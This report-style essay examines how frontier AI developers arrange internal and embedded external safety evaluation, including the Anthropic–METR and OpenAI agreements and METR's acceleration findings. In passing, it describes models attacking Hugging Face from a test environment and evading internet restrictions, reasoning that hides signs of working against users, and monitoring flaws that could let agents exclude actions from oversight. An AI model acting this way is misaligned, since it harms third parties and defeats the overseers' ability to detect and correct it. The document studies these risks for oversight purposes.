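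The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under its eighth commitment on safety, signatories must decide and record who is responsible for giving assurance that they handle severe, large-scale risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company may use its own auditors, outsiders or both for this assurance. The same commitment covers incentives, and signatories agree to give staff who assess risks enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions.

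Assurance is a separate job from oversight. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes, but does not name anyone who provides the board with assurance. It is a public summary, so the full version may do so. A board that receives its information only from the managers it oversees would be responsible for the risks but have no independent source of evidence about them.

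### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get round their rules, made up facts or schemed against their users.

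Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at handling conflicting instructions. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke made-up facts, whereas OpenAI's models refused less but made more mistakes. Both companies published results that favoured a competitor, which is some evidence that they reported honestly.

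The testers were independent in ways that an internal team cannot be. They chose their own tests, and the company under test did not pay them or control their careers. They also brought different habits, and a competitor may immediately see a fault that the developer has stopped noticing after years, such as a tendency to refuse too many questions.

However, the exercise had weaknesses as a check on release decisions. The models were already on sale, so the findings could not stop their release. Each company also knew its own models and tests better than the other's. Anthropic had used versions of its tests while developing Claude, which could make Claude look better in a comparison. It also used Claude to conduct and score many of the conversations, so some results depended on a judge related to some of the models being compared.

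Competitors have mixed incentives when they evaluate each other. Each could gain customers by exposing the other's faults, but each also knew that the other could do the same to it, which gave both a reason to be lenient. Both also benefit if the public concludes that developers can check one another without a regulator. A rival can also lose access to the models. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a commercial dispute, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

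Mutual testing between competitors is therefore most useful for finding faults that an internal team overlooks. To support a release decision, a competitor would have to test the model before release, which would give it an early look at a rival's product. Third-party evaluators avoid that problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four third-party organisations would work inside the company.

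### A design for an imagined developer

A hypothetical developer with 2,000 employees releases three major models a year and wants an internal team of 40 people to test each model for catastrophic risks.

The head of the team reports to a safety committee of the board, whose members hold no shares in the company and have no management role. The committee appoints the head, approves the budget a year ahead and decides on any dismissal. This stops an executive who wants to meet a launch date from cutting the team's budget after a bad result. The evaluators still sit with the researchers and attend their design meetings, because a team that sees only finished models learns about problems too late. The head combines the findings on all risks, so that two specialists don't each miss a danger that involves both hacking and autonomy.

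The developer pays evaluators in cash, with no shares and no bonus for releases. Recruits who already own shares sell them back to the company before they start work. If a comparable engineer receives $300,000 a year in shares, matching this in cash for 40 people costs $12 million a year. This is expensive, but evaluators who held shares would have a financial reason to hope for favourable results. Evaluators also wait a year before they can join a product team, so that they are not testing models built by people they are about to work for. Some good candidates will refuse these terms, particularly those who expect the shares to rise sharply.

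The team can use every version of a model, including versions without safeguards, and can read the training records and monitoring logs without asking the product teams. It has its own allowance of computing power, which product teams cannot borrow during a launch. The allowance should be based on the number of runs the team needs to detect rare behaviour, since a fixed percentage could be far too much for one model and too little for another. If anyone refuses the team access, the team records the refusal in its report to the committee.

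The team proposes thresholds, outside experts comment on them, and the committee approves them before anyone has seen the new model's results. If a rule is ambiguous, the stricter reading applies until the committee decides otherwise, and any change in the wording applies only to later models. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, this would have required the safeguards to be in place before the wording was debated. The stricter reading will sometimes require the company to protect against a risk that does not exist.

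The head of the team can stop a release for up to 30 days. The chief executive cannot lift the hold, but the committee can extend it, or lift it if it records its reasons. The hold is temporary so that the team provides evidence and the committee takes responsibility for the risk. A permanent veto would give the team a reason to defend every model it had let through. If the team stops one in six of the developer's three releases a year, for an average of two weeks, the developer loses about one week a year.

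The hold also applies before employees start using a powerful model widely. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a check that begins at public release can come too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

A separate head of internal audit, who also reports to the board, checks the evaluation team's own work, which would otherwise go unexamined. Auditors pick some tests at random and trace each conclusion back to the original runs. They also check whether the thresholds were set before the results came in.

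All these protections depend on the committee, which a founder with enough votes could replace. The developer can make that harder by requiring in its charter that it publish its reasons for removing any committee member or the head of the team. An American president must similarly give Congress the reasons for removing the Pentagon's test director.

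## Bringing outside evaluators inside an AI developer

Even a well-protected internal team belongs to the company whose models it tests, so developers have also used outside evaluators for years. Until 2026, most of these evaluators saw only the models, not what went on inside the company.

### What testing from outside leaves unseen

An outside evaluator usually works through an application programming interface (API), a connection for sending prompts to a model and receiving its answers. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 covered areas such as deception, hacking and long autonomous tasks.

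These tests gave outsiders little power. METR later asked people not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that those findings would affect a release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, still presented third-party assessment as a supplement to internal teams' work.

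Evaluators who have only API access can test how a model answers, but they cannot see what jobs the developer gives its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code), which passwords those agents can use, or whether anyone reads the alerts when one misbehaves.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, argues that this gap has become more dangerous because developers now use their most capable models for their own research. Some of these models are never sold, so a check that begins with a planned release would miss them.

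Tests of a finished model can also miss behaviour that was visible during training. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may show signs of working against its users partway through training, then learn to leave them out of its written reasoning, so an evaluator who sees only the final version would not see those signs there.

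If a developer built a copy of its internal systems for a remote evaluator, the evaluator would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the developer would have to update it whenever its tools or permissions changed. Remote access also gives attackers more chances to steal a password. An evaluator on the premises can use a company laptop in a locked room, much as the European Central Bank's inspectors do when they visit a bank.

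An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. They can test systems, question staff and read internal records, then compare the results. For example, if an engineer explains how the company handles alerts, the evaluator can check that account against the incident log, then set off an alert and see who responds. Only the test alert produces independent evidence, because the engineer's account and the log both come from the developer. Embedding makes such tests possible, but an evaluator who only reads reports still depends on the developer's evidence.

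### From a pilot to a promise

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer's internal systems. The employee found weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR drew on the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered other developers. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. METR's account of the pilot mentions no formal way to escalate a finding if Anthropic had ignored it.

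METR then took part in two exercises at OpenAI that summer, the first of which resembled the pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but had an escort and used laptops that never left the building. They also found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to reveal that it had done so.

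The other exercise was an investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators came from METR and one came from Redwood. OpenAI first gave them two days on site. Early versions of their report left questions open, so OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days. The extra time let them ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and request a fuller set of transcripts.

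The investigation still had large gaps after six days. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong. Greenblatt's frankness is to the investigation's credit, but readers should put less weight on any of the agents' findings that no person checked.

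On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He committed Anthropic to hosting them continuously whether or not competitors did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

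Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), its steps are voluntary and include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. This is less than Altman had promised, because a company could meet it with an evaluator who never worked on site.

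The details took longer to settle. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. It announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November.

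### The agreements compared

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, adds access like an employee's and has publication rights similar to those of the second.

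OpenAI has no tiers and agreed separate terms with each evaluator. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcements in his newsletter, thezvi. In the table, "not specified" means the published accounts of the agreement do not settle the point.

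| Evaluator | People and time | Systems and records | Contact with employees | Money and business ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture | Employees may talk to them as to a colleague, except on those subjects | Takes no money from AI companies | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can criticise them |
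| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Not specified | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Not specified | Not specified | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Not specified; investment planned over five years | Will test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Details unsettled | Anthropic pays; Accenture is its largest user of Claude Code | More limited than METR's |
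| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training versions and data, and monitoring systems | Approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive talk with others | Not specified | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not specified | One very large training run, with model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Not specified | Takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
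| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, selected models, safety documents | Approved researchers | Not specified | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not specified | The inner workings of models during training, using Goodfire's own platform | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion | Will publish some of what it learns |

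METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it follow a question from one part of the company to another, while its agreement with OpenAI lets it choose its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a broader review of its monitoring, though the two organisations have not yet settled the scope.

METR has already used its right to describe redactions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

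SecureBio's position is the weakest on publication, because it needs permission to publish its work at Anthropic. It has published reports on OpenAI's models independently of OpenAI and intends to keep doing so when it would help transparency. Anthropic let it publish a pilot review of an earlier risk report, and says it will consider giving it more access and freedom after the present one.

### Who pays, and who chooses

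Accenture, a large consulting company, will work at Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's stated reason is that neither kind of fund exists yet.

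Accenture's other business interests may create a larger conflict than the fee. Accenture is the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. If its evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues might have to explain to clients why they had recommended it. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the staff of a new evaluation unit might well depend on them. The same experience with businesses is Anthropic's stated reason for choosing Accenture, which knows how companies use these systems.

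METR avoids this conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, its funding comes from private donors, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It would therefore lose no fee over an unfavourable report, but it could lose its access, which an evaluator may value more than money.

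The source of donations matters too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the main evaluators form a small group linked by effective altruism charities and by people who move between evaluators, charities and AI companies. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

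Bak-Coleman identifies real ways that incentives could influence an evaluator, but he does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. Even evaluators acting in good faith may make the same mistakes if they share donors, former employers and ideas about AI risk. OpenAI's four evaluators are also examining mostly different things, so each conclusion will usually rest on one organisation's work.

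A pooled fund would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but developers could still choose lenient evaluators unless somebody else made the appointments. In Gujarat, the pollution regulator's reform took control of both payment and appointment away from the plants. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, but a fund could at least choose from several that had offered to do a particular job.

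### Testing the terms against proposed standards

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter's five conditions concern independence, a range of viewpoints, openness, protection from retaliation, and access. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. Staff of Transluce and METR also signed the letter. Evaluators therefore helped write the standard that readers might use to judge them, though some of the agreements do not meet it.

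The letter's independence rules bar a developer from owning or governing its evaluator, tying payment to the findings, or having other significant business with the evaluator. Accenture's use of Claude Code appears to break the last rule. Goodfire is harder to judge. It reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it, which suggests some independence, but it will use its platform to help OpenAI's researchers debug their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it resembles a supplier's service more than an inspection.

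OpenAI does better on the second condition because it chose four organisations with different specialities. Anthropic has only one evaluator in its top tier so far, although it is talking to others, including Hugging Face.

METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the letter's standard for openness. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect such things as security, privacy and intellectual property. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to a developer's board without management filtering the message. SecureBio's need for approval falls short of the standard, and so does the ban on Transluce publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to examine those unreleased models.

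The fourth condition covers retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, but not an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman also sees this omission as a weakness of AEF-1. A developer can punish a critic without breaking an agreement, by not renewing it. A long agreement would help, particularly if the developer had to publish its reasons for ending it early.

The signatories want evaluators to see what a senior employee doing similar work could see, except data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic nearly meets this standard, but Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the need is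 strong enough. The precaution is reasonable, but Anthropic decides when the need is strong enough.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices: what to examine, how to gather evidence, how long to stay, when to come, what the contract guarantees, what to publish, and how to escalate a finding.

They want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's first four agreements focus on alignment, with some work on monitoring. None is mainly about agents' permissions, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face had got around restrictions on their internet access.

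Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, because an assessment can become outdated as soon as the developer changes a model or its permissions. Anthropic has promised METR this kind of presence. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are closer to what Charnock and colleagues would accept as a stopgap. A fixed visit is easier to staff and plan, but it can be too short. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the first two days were not enough even to resolve questions about the data.

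If evaluators cannot stay permanently, the timing of their visits matters. A developer that invites them whenever it likes may choose a moment when it expects good news. Regular visits prevent that but give the developer time to make conditions look better than usual. Charnock and colleagues also suggest visits after set events, such as an incident or a jump in capability, though the developer may be the only one who knows that one has happened. Surprise visits, like those food inspectors make, would show normal conditions, but arranging secure access at short notice is expensive.

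The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, along with a reply in which the developer gives reasons for rejecting any recommendation. A named senior employee should be accountable for this reply, and evaluators should be able to take serious unresolved problems to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. Voluntary agreements are unlikely to require reporting to the government, because a developer that agreed to it might face legal trouble that its competitors avoid.

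OpenAI also negotiated different terms with each of its evaluators instead of using the standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Anthropic's rule, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the condition about dependence would raise doubts about any evaluation unit that Anthropic pays for. The rule as worded also covers only the developer under evaluation, so an evaluator who owned shares in a competitor could still gain from a harsh report.

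### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly compare them with Altman's promise in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that the evaluators have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and even an employee could hardly do the job under these conditions.

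Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluation teams and can choose which of its staff they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says that evaluators get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing its safety claims. A spokesperson adds that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company also says the programme meets its commitments under the White House accord.

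Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published nearly seven weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. Apollo's assignment follows this plan. It will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Six people with good data might settle a narrow claim like this more convincingly than they could inspect a whole company.

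The four agreements may satisfy the accord, but they do not yet fulfil Altman's promise, and OpenAI's answer about standards does not explain the gap. "Employee-like access" has a fairly clear meaning without an industry standard, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it a month earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

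Approving evaluators individually is less objectionable than it sounds. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a government's consent for each inspector it sends, partly to protect industrial secrets, and OpenAI has a similar worry about competitors. The critics have a stronger case against the choice of employees, because it affects what evaluators can find out.

Suppose that three of a developer's 300 technical employees know about a serious fault in its monitoring, and an evaluator can interview 20 people. If the evaluator picks them at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the three is:

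1 − (280/300 × 279/299 × 278/298) ≈ 19%

If the developer picks the 20 interviewees, the chance that they include someone who knows about the fault could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the evaluator would not know what it is. Letting employees approach the evaluator could be more useful than adding interviews, because the three who know about the fault are aware that they have relevant information.

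### What employees may tell an evaluator

Under Apollo's agreement, employees outside the approved list may approach its evaluators, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

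This rule is useful because staff can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But it also lets management know what employees are saying, so an employee who has seen a problem may decide that a conversation is not worth the risk. If confirmation is refused, the public learns only that something is missing.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October makes this risk seem more serious, whichever explanation is right. The employees say the company was punishing them for speaking out or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says it was enforcing its rules on sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and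 says nobody had a good answer.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee could have broken a confidentiality rule by sharing information to help a safety investigation. Whether the dismissals were fair would then depend on what the rule said, whether the employees could have known that it applied, and how OpenAI treated people who broke it for other reasons, none of which is public.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. This rule allows conversation by default and has only three exceptions to remember, whereas a list of approved people forbids conversation unless someone has allowed it.

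Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve any legal right to report wrongdoing and protect people who use it from retaliation by the developer or by their own evaluation organisation. A developer could go further and promise in writing not to discipline anyone for answering an embedded evaluator honestly on an agreed subject. Because the evaluator is already bound to keep secrets, this would carry a much lower risk of leaks than letting staff speak to the press.

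### Resident inspectors and the danger of capture

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. The American regulator of national banks keeps examiners permanently inside banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. In both industries, the government concluded that inspectors who visited only occasionally would miss too much.

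Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner or nuclear inspector works for a public authority and has legal powers, and the bank or plant cannot remove them. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and they can publish criticism but cannot order changes. They may also have more reason than a nuclear inspector to stay on good terms with their hosts.

People who work inside another organisation for years may come to see problems as its staff do. Regulators guard against this kind of capture with rotation and cooling-off rules. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar limit on taking a top financial job with a client.

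These rules show that lawmakers feared capture, but not how often it happens. Charnock and colleagues warn that long-term proximity could threaten independence, but they cite no measurements showing that resident examiners went easier on banks than visiting ones did. The two groups would be hard to compare because resident examiners work at the largest banks. Resident examiners may also report fewer faults either because they have become lenient or because the bank fixes faults as soon as they point them out.

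It is reasonable to guard against capture, but nobody can say how much closeness alone would change an AI evaluator's findings. In the laboratory experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents who had got to know their clients were not significantly more biased than those who had not, but the acquaintance was brief. Many of Boeing's certification staff reported pressure from the company, but Boeing also paid their salaries.

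Both remedies would have major drawbacks here, because an evaluator needs months to understand a developer's systems and could earn far more by working for one. Charnock and colleagues also think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical, because so few people have the right experience. They prefer to disclose and manage such ties, but experiments suggest that disclosure alone can do little or even make matters worse.

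They propose a cheaper safeguard for long assessments, in which colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers have no social ties at the developer that might discourage criticism. Anthropic's agreement makes this harder, because the six METR staff work behind an information barrier that excludes even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the people best placed to notice a change in the team's judgment from seeing the evidence. Anthropic could solve this by clearing one or two METR reviewers to read the evidence without working in its offices.

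METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and it published two reviews in October and November, after its staff had started working inside the company. These reviews and the embedded team's findings therefore don't count as verdicts from separate evaluators.

### What the law requires

Embedded evaluation remains voluntary, but some laws and codes now call for outsiders to check AI developers. Under Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also hire a third party every year to independently audit whether it has complied with these requirements.

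The first duty requires a company to describe an approach, which it could do even if it made little use of outsiders. The annual audit is stronger, but it concerns compliance, so it could mostly examine the developer's governance rather than its models. For example, an auditor might confirm that the developer has a framework and follows it, but not test whether the monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent.

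California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default. Developers can make these assessments themselves. Charnock and colleagues chose a quarterly schedule for embedded evaluators' reports partly to match this one, so that if both existed, the state could compare the company's summary with an outside view.

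The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. API access may be enough for much of this testing.

European officials are also trying to define which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the Commission's AI Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they assess and would have to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. In its report of 21 October, the AI Office says its views may still change.

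A scoring system like this could make it harder for a developer to call an outside firm independent when it isn't. An evaluator that the developer pays and does business with would presumably score badly on financial independence. But a high score would not give an evaluator a right to work inside the company. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would still need a yearly compliance auditor in Illinois and outside model tests in Europe. As Charnock and colleagues describe these duties, neither would entitle anyone to a desk, a company laptop or a private conversation with an engineer.

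## Reporting findings and checking that the evaluators find what is there

Even if an evaluator has a desk inside the company and permission to talk to engineers, their findings may be softened or lost before they reach the people who decide, or the evaluator may miss the worst faults.

### From draft to decision

Suppose a fire investigator on the home battery company's outside panel opens a battery and measures 100 degrees inside a cell. The investigator should write up the result, because whoever chooses the words decides how alarming the result sounds. The engineers then read the draft and send written corrections to facts such as the charging rate, so that anyone can later see whether "overheats" became "runs warm" because of a new measurement or a complaint.

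If the draft contains trade secrets, someone with no responsibility for the launch date should decide what to remove, and the investigator should state which conclusions depend on the removed parts. A named manager then has until a fixed date to accept the finding or give reasons for rejecting it. If the manager doesn't reply by then, the finding goes to the board automatically. Once the company reports a repair, the investigator measures again.

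Organisations can easily skip this last step. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings on its monitoring system. Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that one of the flaws could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

Checking facts can also change both sides' documents. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked for more evidence after reading drafts, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. The revisions probably improved both documents, but readers of the final versions cannot see where the two organisations originally disagreed.

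### When the developer writes up the results

Google DeepMind pays outside groups to test its models, and describes the process in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The groups design their own tests of risks such as hacking and help with weapons. They send Google DeepMind their reports, along with their prompts and the model's answers. The company's experts then rate how severe each problem is, and the company publishes its own summary.

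The groups therefore choose their methods but don't control what readers learn. Suppose a group finds 12 harmful answers and considers four of them serious, while the company, which knows what other safeguards it has, considers only one serious. The company may be right, but it could report one serious problem in its summary without revealing that the group disagreed. Publishing both ratings would solve this with almost no extra work.

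Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a summary's wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

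METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

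In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have found out how close the private estimate was to two.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

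METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with a larger assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If the speedup is large, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards against them.

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the work was separate from the embedded evaluation Anthropic announced in October and began well before it.

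Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, such as the computing power used, internal surveys, forecasts and about 15 interviews with staff. METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR believed to be the company's best-informed people on the subject, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback.

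METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. As usual, it took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

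That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, for example about how much tasks vary in difficulty, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

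METR also considered informal emoji polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, research overall might not speed up as much, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions by itself.

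### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did not stop METR from publishing its main conclusions, even though they cast doubt on the company's own public report.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

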